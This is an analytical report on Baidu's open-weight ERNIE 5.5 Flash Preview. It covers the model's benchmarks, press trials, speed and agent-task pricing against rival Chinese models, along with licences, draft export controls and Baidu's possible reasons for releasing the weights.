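A new model's rating is also uncertain. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance could easily put it about 20 points too high or too low. The Preview had been public for only a day when 钛媒体 published its article, although the site may have tested it before the launch. 紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) gave the same rating and the same two places on 24 November. Ratings usually move a little as votes come in and new models join, so the outlet may have repeated the earlier figures.

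Users voting on web pages can see whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but they are unlikely to notice code that is insecure or hard to maintain. This may help explain why the Preview did so well here but came behind Hy4 and DeepSeek on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering more broadly.

### Two press trials

Journalists from two Chinese outlets tried the Preview and published their results on 12 November.

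雷峰网 asked the model for a 2D rhythm game called *PUNCH! RETURN!*, in which the player hits things in time with the music. Its reporters told the model to act as a whole team of game developers and create a cartoon world full of minor characters, each with its own movements and reactions to the player's successes and mistakes. After several rounds of generation, which took about 7 minutes 32 seconds in total, the reporters had a game that ran. Its characters appeared in sequence, it judged the player's timing, and it showed a result at the end.

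This is difficult because many parts of the program have to react to the same events. 雷峰网 gives the example of a character that becomes nervous after several missed beats. If the code that tracks its mood is faulty, the character may never calm down, and the other characters' reactions go wrong too.

钛媒体 tried a wider range of tasks:

| Task | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Web quiz about friendship, with six questions and a results card | 136.88 seconds |
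| 3D version of the board game gomoku | Under 2 minutes |
| Business board game in the style of Monopoly | Nearly 20 minutes |
| 15-second video on the history of Western art | 40 minutes |
| 32-page report on the memory-chip industry | Under 5 minutes |

The reviewer liked the quiz's muted colours and old archive-folder design, and found that the model had added sensible details the prompt didn't mention. He or she was less enthusiastic about the gomoku game, since most models now produce much the same result from a one-sentence request. In the videos, complicated movements and long shots still needed work.

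The industry report is the hardest of these to judge by looking at it. Playing a faulty game usually reveals its faults, but a wrong figure on page 20 of a report looks just like a correct one. The model wrote 32 pages of claims about chip prices in five minutes, and an analyst would need far longer to check them.

Baidu's own demonstrations were more ambitious. In one, the Preview spent 11 hours building a martial-arts game in Unreal Engine 5.8, a professional tool for making games. The Preview can't see images, so it turned visual faults, such as a character floating above the ground, into measurements a program could test, then changed the code until the tests passed. 雷峰网 considered this closer to real development than producing a working program in one attempt. In another demonstration, the model wrote more than 10,000 lines of code for a two-minute animation of a pelican cycling through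 20 artistic styles.

A single demonstration can show that a model can do a task, but it is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%, by the usual statistical standard. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below about 74%. Both figures assume that nobody chose which attempts to show, and a company launching a product naturally picks its best examples. Journalists who set their own tasks avoid some of that problem, but neither trial included a blind comparison with another model. 雷峰网 cautioned that one case can't establish how reliable the model is.

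### How fast does it write?

Baidu says that the Preview generates more than 200 tokens a second for a single user on Qianfan. 雷峰网 converts this to at least 150 Chinese characters a second. Most people read far more slowly, at several hundred characters a minute, although 雷峰网 comments that the output roughly keeps pace with reading. The extra speed makes little difference to someone reading an answer, but it matters in agent work, where the model generates a lot of text that nobody reads. In Baidu's film demonstrations, for example, the model ran for one to two hours on each film, with a median of about 170 tool calls.

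钛媒体's quiz provides a speed measurement from outside Baidu, and it is higher than the company's claim. The model used about 46,000 tokens in 136.88 seconds, which is about 336 a second, though the outlet reports nearly 350. The outlet doesn't say that all 46,000 were output. If the total includes text that the model read, such as the prompt and its own earlier work, it wrote more slowly. At exactly 200 tokens a second, it would have written about 27,000 tokens in that time and read the other 19,000. The trial is therefore consistent with Baidu's claim, but it doesn't show that the model writes at 336 tokens a second.

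How long a task takes also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A model that writes half as fast as a rival but needs only a third as many tokens finishes first, and it costs less if the price per token is the same. The 46,000 tokens for a six-question quiz would be easier to judge next to a rival's total for the same prompt.

All these figures describe Baidu's own service, and people who run the weights themselves will get different speeds.

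### The best models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* shows how a more complete outside test would work. The company runs models through nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its own version of AutomationBench, and also records speed, the number of tokens written and the average cost per task. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview's lead over Hy4 and DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its narrow lead over DeepSeek on AutomationBench, need this kind of check. An earlier Baidu model, ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview, has no score there, and the page states that no public API was available. Tests of the new model don't have to wait for an API, because anyone with a suitable server can now run it without Baidu's help.

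The Preview is among the leading open-weight models but not at the top. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it in the vote on web pages, and Hy4 has the better record in Baidu's own tests. The Preview is strongest at office work, but its winning score on SpreadsheetBench was only 36.4, so a company would still have to check most of the spreadsheets it produced.

The best closed models are further ahead, though Baidu's results don't show by how much. In the launch chart, other models probably beat the Preview on Terminal-Bench and OfficeQA. None of them were among the four rivals in the table, and some were probably closed. It is reasonable for a Flash model to trail the best closed models. Its intended customers will find it more relevant that the Preview beat GLM-5.3, which ranks above GLM-5.3-Flash in Zhipu's range, on at least twelve of the thirteen benchmarks.

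These results also come from an unfinished model. At Baidu's conference on 12 November, Sun Tianxiang (孙天祥), who has run the company's foundation-model research since July, said his team was working to remove "Preview" from the name as soon as possible.

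## Which models do other Chinese developers open, and which do they keep closed?

By November 2026, DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, had published the weights of their flagships, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had kept theirs closed. Free weights were already common among Flash models, the class that includes ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and developers competed hard on price.

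### The models closest in size

Baidu compared the Base with models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi that have between 284 and 310 billion parameters. The table adds two newer models. The fourth column shows how much memory a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors would have left after loading the weights at eight bits per parameter. The server needs that space for users' KV caches and the program's working data.

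| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory left | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 356 GB | DeepSeek retired it on 10 September |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 295 billion | 21 billion | 345 GB | Tencent had moved on to Hy4 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 310 billion | 15 billion | 330 GB | Xiaomi retired it on 21 October |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 280 billion | 14 billion | 360 GB | Current |
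| Tencent Hy4 flash | 224 billion | 12 billion | 416 GB | Current |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 88 GB | Current |

DeepSeek and Xiaomi had each stopped selling one of Baidu's three comparison models before Baidu published its results on 5 November. DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and now sends requests for the old model to the new one. Xiaomi moved its customers from MiMo-V2.5 to the MiMo-V2.6 family, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026).

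Tencent, the owner of WeChat, launched Hy4 flash on 16 November, while the Preview was available only through Baidu's API. It published the weights on 18 November, six days before Baidu published the Preview's, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). Tencent released a base model at the same time.

Tencent's Hy4 flash and ERNIE 5.5 Flash have a lot in common. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026) lists 512 selectable experts in each of Hy4 flash's mixture-of-experts layers, one shared expert, and a conventional first layer, all of which ERNIE also has. Hy4 flash uses sixteen of the selectable experts per token, while ERNIE uses ten. Tencent put about 64 billion of Hy4 flash's parameters into Engram, a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. A lookup takes very little computation, so these parameters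 add knowledge while barely slowing the model.

ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Hy4 flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash all accept about a million tokens, so a long context window no longer sets a model apart. Of these four, only ERNIE can't take images as input.

### Why around 300 billion parameters?

At eight bits per parameter, a model of this size fits on one common data-centre server with 640 gigabytes of memory and leaves more than half of that free. A larger model may need two servers, which doubles the minimum purchase and makes the processors exchange data over slower connections. Tencent's flagship, Hy4, has 770 billion parameters and would need 770 gigabytes at eight bits, too much for one such server. The launch commands for Hy3-preview on hy3-preview.pages.dev, an unofficial site, split the model across eight processors, the number in one server.

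Within that limit, a developer wants many total parameters but few active ones. The first five models in the table use between 4.6% and 7.1% of their parameters for each token.

DeepSeek and Tencent probably reached this size independently. The unofficial site dates Hy3-preview's release to 23 April 2026, and overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) dates DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro to 24 April. DeepSeek probably released the first V4-Flash alongside V4-Pro. Pre-training takes weeks or months, so neither company could have copied the other's finished model. A better explanation for the similar sizes is that both companies had to serve customers with similar hardware. Baidu may well have had V4-Flash in mind when it planned ERNIE 5.5 Flash, since the two are almost identical in size, but it has not said so.

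The newest models have moved away from this size in both directions. DeepSeek nearly doubled the total in V4.1-Flash but reduced the computation for reading. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. For a task with 2 million tokens of input and 200,000 of output, we can multiply active parameters by tokens:

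DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 8 billion × 2 million + 16 billion × 0.2 million = 19.2 × 10¹⁵

ERNIE 5.5 Flash: 14 billion × 2.2 million = 30.8 × 10¹⁵

DeepSeek's model therefore needs about 38% less computation for this task, although it is twice as large. This comparison leaves out attention between tokens. The model's disadvantage is that its weights leave only 88 gigabytes of memory free on the server, though DeepSeek says its KV cache takes a quarter as much of the processors' memory as the previous generation's. The company invited customers planning deployments on 2,000 GPUs to get in touch, so it seems to have large providers in mind.

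On 26 November, TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026) reported that Tencent had published compressed weights of Hy4 flash for desktop computers. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 110 gigabytes, so a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of shared memory could just hold it, whereas ERNIE 5.5 Flash would need 140 gigabytes.

### The price of one agent task

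A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so an agent has to send the whole history of its work each time it asks the model for the next step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and makes 20 calls, and each call adds 10,000 tokens of output to the history. The first call sends 5,000 tokens, the second 15,000 and the last 195,000:

input = 20 × 5,000 + 10,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 2 million tokens

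The agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000, and both are billed. The table gives the price of this task at the developers' own rates per million tokens. 钛媒体 reports ERNIE's list price as 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output at peak hours, and half that off-peak. The conversion uses about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the dollar prices in Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs*.

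| Model | Licence | Hours | Input | Output | One task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | MIT | Busy | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.84 |
| | | Quiet | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.42 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Apache 2.0 | Busy | $0.28 | $1.13 | $0.79 |
| | | Quiet | $0.14 | $0.56 | $0.39 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MIT | All | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.34 |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent's own | All | $0.07 | $0.28 | $0.20 |

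Baidu and DeepSeek both charge four times as much for output as for input, and half as much during off-peak hours as during peak hours. The remaining difference between their price lists is about 6%, so Baidu probably based its prices on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rates come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

Baidu also halved its prices for a limited time at launch. With the discount, the task costs 1.4 yuan ($0.20) at quiet hours. Five days later, Tencent charged the same for Hy4 flash at any hour, without a discount. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026) gives Tencent's prices as 0.5 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. These are round numbers, so the match may be a coincidence. Once Baidu's offer ends, though, ERNIE will cost two to four times as much as Hy4 flash. The models have 14 billion and 12 billion active parameters, which is too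 small a difference to account for the price gap.

Some hours are cheaper because a provider pays for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, as Robin Li pointed out in 2024. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, a price list from shortly before V4-Flash was replaced, defines the busy hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, Monday to Friday, which is 35 of the week's 168 hours. An office in New York can work a normal day entirely at the lower rate. DeepSeek has good reason to shift demand, because it cited capacity constraints when users of its chat service ran into limits in November, according to a TechNode headline.

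### Reading the same text again

The actual bill can be much lower, because providers keep the KV cache from one call to the next. The model doesn't have to process the earlier history again, and the provider charges a lower rate for it. In the example, only about 195,000 of the 2 million input tokens are new, and the other 90% are cached.

During off-peak hours, DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached tokens, a fiftieth of the normal input price. This reduces the cost of the task from $0.42 to about $0.15. With their own cached rates, MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs about $0.09 and Hy4 flash $0.08. Neither 钛媒体 nor 雷峰网 lists a cached rate for ERNIE. Without one, ERNIE would cost $0.39, far more than the other three during off-peak hours, so customers planning to use it for agents should first check whether it has one.

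Caching matters even more in tasks with many short steps. If an agent starts with the same 5,000 tokens and makes 170 calls, as in a typical run of Baidu's film demonstrations, and each call adds 1,000 tokens, it writes 170,000 tokens but reads 15.2 million, 99% of them from the cache. The cached tokens would account for 41% of the bill at V4-Flash's last off-peak prices and 26% at V4.1-Flash's prices. DeepSeek says it shrank the cache in V4.1-Flash because charges for cached tokens often make up a large share of agents' costs.

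Tencent reported more than 50 trillion tokens of use on Hy4 flash's first day, according to another TechNode headline. That volume is a poor guide to the model's revenue, because at list prices 50 trillion tokens would cost 25 million yuan (about $3.5 million) if they were all new input, but only 1 million yuan if they were all cached. Some of the use may also have come from Tencent's own apps, where the model was available from the start.

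### What a customer gives up

Tencent charges 6 yuan for input and 18 for output on its flagship, Hy4. Without caching, the example task costs 15.6 yuan, about eleven times as much as on Hy4 flash, although Hy4 uses only about four times as many parameters per token. Its larger cache explains some of the remaining price difference, and Tencent may also charge a premium for its best model.

EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026) reports that Hy4 flash scored 52.2 points in one of Tencent's tests and Hy4 scored 56.2. The task cost 0.038 yuan on the smaller model and about 24 times as much on the flagship, so a million runs would cost 38,000 yuan instead of about 900,000. Many companies would accept four points fewer for that saving, at least if a person or a program can catch the extra mistakes.

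Tencent suggests using Hy4 flash for research, documents, slides and simple web pages, and its larger flagship, Hy4, for long software projects, according to Local Model Watch's summary of the model card. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tencent used Hy4 to improve Hy4 flash in post-training, and then used reinforcement learning to make Hy4 flash's output about half as long. Shorter output lowers the cost of a task even if the price per token stays the same.

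*DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (Shen, 2026) describes similar savings among users of DeepSeek's model. One user said that a day of long, difficult tasks on V4-Flash cost $0.31, while similar tasks a week earlier had cost $35 on Kimi K3 and models with similar prices. This is one person's account in an article that collects enthusiastic posts, and the tasks weren't identical. But the difference is about a hundredfold, so the savings would still be large even if the comparison were off by a lot.

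### Other companies sell the same models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control what other companies charge for it. On 4 December, ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eight companies selling access to Xiaomi's model. The cheapest, Featherless, charged $0.063 for input and $0.20 for output, which made the example task about half as expensive as it was through Xiaomi. Featherless was also faster, at 563 tokens a second compared with Xiaomi's 29. Cohere and DeepInfra charged the same as Xiaomi and were four to six times as fast.

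V4-Flash shows how this protects customers. Its launch price was apparently $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, the figures on DeepSeek's developer page. By August, DeepSeek was charging $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak and twice that at peak hours. Without caching, this raised the price of the example task from $0.34 to between $0.57 and $1.14. Doubleword, an outside host, sold the same model for $0.09 and $0.18, which made the task $0.22, or $0.12 for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for the result.

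Other hosts also kept V4-Flash available after DeepSeek retired it. On 4 December, almost three months later, OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts, still offered it at $0.045 for input and $0.27 for output. The site overfeed.news attributes OpenRouter's price changes to DeepSeek, probably mistakenly, since DeepSeek no longer sells the model. The input price nearly tripled on 3 December and fell back a day later, which looks more like OpenRouter switching between hosts.

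Apache 2.0 allows other companies to sell access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview in the same way. Customers therefore have a reason to pay Baidu's list price only if no other host charges less, or if they want something else that Qianfan provides.

### Licences

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek and Xiaomi use for their current models, is shorter than Apache 2.0. It requires little more than including the copyright notice and licence text when passing the model on. Unlike Apache 2.0, it contains no explicit patent permission. Actu Alt Plus' *23 fois moins cher que Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms the MIT licence for the MiMo-V2.6 weights.

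Tencent's choice of licences, like Baidu's, was unexpected. It released the flagship Hy4 under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), but put the cheaper Hy4 flash under its own Tencent Hy License. The smaller model is easier for competitors to host, which may be why Tencent wanted more control over it, but the company has not explained the difference.

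Several of Tencent's earlier licences excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and required very large companies to ask for permission. A European company would need to read the terms of Hy4 flash to know whether it may use the model. Local Model Watch, which tests some of the models it covers, has a section in its Hy4 flash article on measurements it did not make because of the licence.

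In this respect, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview has an advantage over the model that undercuts its price the most. The advantage is smaller over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, since most companies can use MIT-licensed models just as freely.

### Who opens a flagship?

| Developer | Flagship | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | Open since April 2026 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open since 21 September 2026 |
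| Tencent | Hy4, 770 billion parameters | Open since 20 November 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Closed, judging by Code Arena |
| ByteDance | The models behind Doubao | Closed |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.1 | Closed |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only open-weight model ahead of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview in the Code Arena ranking. Qwen3.8-Max was also ahead, so it must be closed. Alibaba had built its reputation among developers on open Qwen models, but by April Thorbecke was already describing its retreat from open releases. ByteDance has opened smaller models, such as the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS in 2025, but has kept its best ones closed.

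The open flagships are strong models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index at its release, more than any other open-weight model and two points more than xAI's closed Grok 4.6 (Franzen, *'Better than DeepSeek'*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken the lead. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

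DeepSeek says that its open-weight V4.1-Flash beats its flagship, V4-Pro, so for a while the best model it sold was a Flash model with open weights. On 14 September, it began sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash as a temporary measure until V4.1-Pro is ready.

Some developers sell access for a short time before they publish the weights. Tencent waited 16 days with Hy4 and two with Hy4 flash, and Baidu waited 13 with the Preview. DeepSeek, however, published V4.1-Flash's weights at launch. A two-week delay lets the developer reach customers first and gives it time to find faults, but it is too short to earn back much of the cost of training. On 4 November, Tencent (2026) said it would publish Hy4's weights and system cards, which describe a model and its testing, in the coming days. The files released with Hy4 included a safety evaluation card.

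Chinese developers as a group became somewhat more open during 2026, although Alibaba had retreated from open releases by April and ByteDance's policy did not change. By the end of November, Tencent had gone from opening a 295-billion-parameter preview to opening its flagship under a standard licence, Xiaomi had opened its best model, and Baidu had returned to open general-purpose models with ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Alibaba's withdrawal may still matter more to developers than Xiaomi's release, because Alibaba had been one of the most important suppliers of open models.

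### The draft export controls

China's government has encouraged open models. The State Council, the country's cabinet, supported open-source AI communities in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan and encouraged universities to count students' contributions to open projects towards their credits. A year later, the state-run *Global Times* published Shen's collection of praise for V4-Flash.

On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives open-source exports a simpler licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent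 misuse.

The exemption should cover models that developers have already released. A company in Germany that downloaded ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview in November, for example, would have a model that was public before any final rules. But new weights aren't yet public when a developer first uploads them, and uploading them to an American platform such as Hugging Face could itself count as an export. The simpler procedure suggests that the ministry expects some developers to need a licence for such uploads.

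Developers would face fewer obstacles if they kept a restricted model closed. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. A company could keep a restricted model on servers in China and sell access to foreign customers, but might need permission to publish the weights. This could push developers to keep their flagships closed, since those models are the most likely to contain restricted technology. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish early, because a model already public when the final list takes effect should fall under the exemption.

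The draft hasn't stopped large releases. Tencent opened Hy4 and Hy4 flash after the announcement, and Baidu opened both versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If the rules apply to ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Baidu may need a licence to publish the finished version, because the exemption for the Preview would not automatically extend to new weights.

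## Why did Baidu open a Flash model when similar ones were already free?

Baidu has not said what it hopes to gain by giving ERNIE 5.5 Flash away. DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi had already released similar models for free, so Baidu probably gave up little by doing the same, and its fast-growing cloud business stood to gain from any extra users. Most of the other explanations have some support, but the dates rule out the idea that Baidu released the model to prepare for its change of listing in Hong Kong.

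### What Baidu has said

On the release page for the Base model, Baidu lists only benefits to others, mainly developers, who save money on pre-training and can spend it on the abilities they care about. A university could give the same reasons, so they don't explain why a publicly traded company would pay for pre-training and charge nothing for the result.

Baidu said even less about its motives for opening the Preview. Its launch announcement, as 雷峰网 reported it, gave the licence, the deadline for the weights and the software that would run them. *百度Q3财报：总营收308亿元，AI业务收入占比连续三季过半* (杨, 2026) quotes Robin Li's statement from Baidu's third-quarter results, published on 16 November. Li promised to keep investing firmly in AI and did not mention open weights. *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (东方财富网, 2026), a short account of that evening's earnings call, does not mention them either. It covers cloud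 revenue and how soon the investment in cloud pays off.

At Baidu World on 12 November, twelve days before the Preview's weights came out, Li recalled that Baidu's gains from fine-tuning open models were soon lost when the models were upgraded. According to Liu, Baidu therefore barred its business departments from training models and gave the job to a dedicated department. When agents became fashionable, the business departments rushed into those too, which spread resources thinly and lowered the success rate. Baidu began holding monthly meetings to make them do fewer things.

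Li was describing a management mistake, so his remark is weaker evidence than it first appears that he still prefers closed models. His remedy was to centralise training, which a company can do with open or closed weights. But his story raises doubts about the Base, which Baidu had released a week earlier so that others could train it further. A company that trains it will face the same problem when a better model arrives, and Li didn't explain why outsiders should expect to do better than Baidu's own departments.

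The rest is inference, though some of it starts from facts that Baidu has confirmed.

| Possible reason | Established fact | What commentators or outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| Regaining developers' attention | In August, Baidu said it would return ERNIE to the top tier | That open weights were part of the plan |
| Selling cloud services | Baidu's cloud revenue nearly doubled in a year | That a free model brings in cloud customers |
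| Selling Kunlun chips | Li expects the running of models to drive demand for chips | That people who download ERNIE will use Kunlun chips |
| A new team | Sun Tianxiang took over model research in July | That he pushed for open weights |
| The Hong Kong listing | The change took effect on 1 September | That Baidu timed the release for investors |
| Low cost | Rivals had published similar models | That Baidu saw little to lose |

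### ERNIE's lost audience

By June 2026, ERNIE was no longer among China's ten most-used AI apps. *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场* (王圆磊, 2026) cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile that put ByteDance's Doubao first with 382 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen second with 167 million and DeepSeek third with 130 million. The tenth app had 6.2 million, so ERNIE must have had fewer. A different tracker counted 13 million users for Baidu's chatbot in January 2025.

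The ranking covers only stand-alone AI apps. Baidu's main app, which puts AI answers at the top of its search results, had 604 million monthly users in September, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). That was 51 million fewer than in the first quarter. Baidu's office agent DuMate (百度搭子) reached tenth place among AI apps the same month.

Baidu's managers knew that ERNIE had slipped. In August they said it would return to the industry's top tier, which TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) describes as a target rather than an achievement. If Baidu wanted developers to help with this, it had to make the model easy to adopt. Baidu did so by releasing the Preview under a standard licence, on the sites where developers look for models, with software ready to run it.

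Baidu also had recent evidence that a free model could get noticed. *李彦宏，穿越“奥德赛时期”* (李娜娜, 2026), a flattering profile of Li, reports that Unlimited-OCR, the document reader Baidu opened in June, reached the top of Hugging Face's worldwide trending list. Opening the Preview also placed it in a smaller category, with a more attractive ranking. In Code Arena's vote on web pages, it ranked second among open-weight models and fourth among Chinese ones.

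Developers and app users are different audiences. Kimi models lead the open-weight field, but Kimi's app ranked ninth in June with 7.3 million users, about a fiftieth of Doubao's. Baidu therefore had little reason to expect free weights to bring people back to ERNIE's app. It might reasonably have hoped for more attention from programmers, but ERNIE 4.5 suggests that this attention fades, since hardly anyone was still downloading its largest models by the following spring.

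This motive would also have been a reason to open ERNIE 5.1, which would surely have drawn more attention. Baidu may have chosen Flash partly because ERNIE 5.1 is nearly three times as large, so fewer developers could have tried it.

### Free weights and rented servers

Baidu's accounts make the cloud explanation plausible. The company's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 30.8 billion yuan, 1% less than a year earlier. The table covers Baidu's main business, which excludes the video service iQiyi, using figures 快马财媒 took from the results.

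| Source of revenue (billion yuan) | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0% |
| AI-based advertising | 2.8 | 2.4 | −15% |
| All core AI business | 9.6 | 13.2 | +37% |
| Traditional business, mainly advertising | 12.5 | 9.4 | −24% |

AI brought in 53% of the main business's revenue, up from 39% a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026). All of the growth came from cloud infrastructure, which added 4 billion yuan, while revenue from AI-based advertising shrank and revenue from applications was flat.

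Much of this cloud revenue comes from renting out GPUs, and Baidu is paid whichever model the customer runs. GPU rental revenue rose 191% in a year. Baidu's cloud head, Shen Dou, said on the earnings call that some companies had moved AI from experiments into their core business and now needed computing power regularly. Baidu's three largest GPU customers by contract value all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed this year, one for six times as long as before. These details come from *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), an article in the sponsored section of the business magazine Caixin's website.

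A free model can help a business like this because a company that tries ERNIE and builds a product on it then needs somewhere to run it. Price also matters to these customers, so an efficient Flash model is a better advertisement than an expensive flagship. At Baidu World, Li said many managers complained that they spent more and more on tokens while revenue and profit stayed flat. The sponsored Caixin article also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, in which about a fifth said their employer limited the use of AI because of running costs.

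Baidu also sells access to models by the token. In the third quarter, its revenue from outside customers' token use on Qianfan rose 1,159% from a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Without the amount in yuan, it is hard to tell how much money that growth represents. 东方财富网 reports that GPU rental, Kunlun chips and model services together made up over half of cloud infrastructure revenue, or more than 4.1 billion yuan, but gives no breakdown. The increase can't have resulted from opening ERNIE 5.5 Flash, because the quarter ended five weeks before the Base came out.

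The main weakness of the cloud explanation is that Baidu could already rent servers to people who run other companies' free models. It had sold access to DeepSeek's models since early 2025. At Baidu World it formally launched 词元所 (roughly "Token Exchange"), a marketplace for access to models from many suppliers. On the first day, more than 100 suppliers applied to join and more than 1,000 customers connected, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Such a marketplace does well when good models are plentiful and cheap, regardless of who makes them.

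Having its own model probably gives Baidu an advantage over relying on similar free ones, because the engineers who designed ERNIE know best how to run it fast, and Baidu doesn't depend on a competitor for the next version. But Baidu would have both benefits with a closed ERNIE too. Open weights help Baidu's cloud business only if they bring in customers who would otherwise have ignored ERNIE, and Baidu has published no figures on that.

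### Would an open model sell Kunlun chips?

Li said at Baidu World that customers used to need computing power mainly to train models, but that running them had become equally important. As companies use agents on a large scale, he expects this to become the main long-term source of demand for AI chips. Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, designed its next chip, the M100, to run models, and Baidu expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026. Baidu Cloud has also announced a system that links 1,024 chips, which it plans to offer commercially in 2027.

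More use of ERNIE would therefore suit Baidu, as long as it ran on Kunlun chips. Baidu chooses which chips run the models on Qianfan, and it used ERNIE Evolve to make the Preview much faster on the Kunlun P800. But it can also choose the chips for a closed model. Opening the weights creates extra demand for Kunlun only when someone outside Baidu chooses those chips, and anyone who downloads the Preview can run it on Nvidia chips instead.

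Baidu could sell Kunlun servers with a free model already tuned for the hardware. The most likely buyers are Chinese companies and public bodies that want a private system built from domestic parts. Nobody at Baidu has described the release as a way to sell servers. If that had been the main aim, Baidu would have had good reason to focus the announcement on the Kunlun version, but it instead promoted vLLM and SGLang, which most developers use with Nvidia chips.

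Kunlunxin matters to Baidu's investors as well as its customers. It has begun preparing to list its shares separately in Hong Kong and mainland China. According to 李娜娜's profile, JPMorgan estimated Kunlunxin's value at $40 to 49 billion. On 17 November, Baidu's entire market value was HK$190 billion, about $24 billion. JPMorgan's figure is only an estimate, but a gap this large gives Baidu a strong interest in showing that current models run well on Kunlunxin's chips, though it can do that with a speed test, without releasing free weights.

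### The reorganisation and Sun Tianxiang

Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, led the team that launched the ERNIE chatbot in 2023 and oversaw the company's model research until November 2025. That month, Baidu set up two departments that reported directly to Li, one for foundation models under Wu Tian and one for models built for particular applications under Jia Lei. Wang kept his titles but lost much of his authority over models.

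In May 2026, Baidu put a model committee above the two departments, and the committee also reported to Li. In July, Sun Tianxiang joined the company, replaced Wu as head of foundation models and took a seat on the committee. Sun, who was born in 1997 and has a doctorate from Fudan University, had led MOSS, one of the first Chinese open ChatGPT-style models. He had also founded a company.

雷峰网 presents the Base, ERNIE Evolve and the Preview, all announced within a week, as perhaps part of Sun's first test in the job. One could go further and credit him with the decision to open the model, since Baidu launched both of its closed flagships before he arrived and the first large ERNIE model after his arrival was open. Sun made his name with an open model, so he presumably sees the appeal, and published weights may also help him recruit researchers who want outsiders to see their work.

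One release is a small sample, though, and Baidu had opened ten ERNIE 4.5 models a year before Sun came. He also can't have started all the work on ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Four months was long enough for pre-training, but Baidu's researchers first had to test the model's several new components on smaller models, and some of that work had probably begun under Wu.

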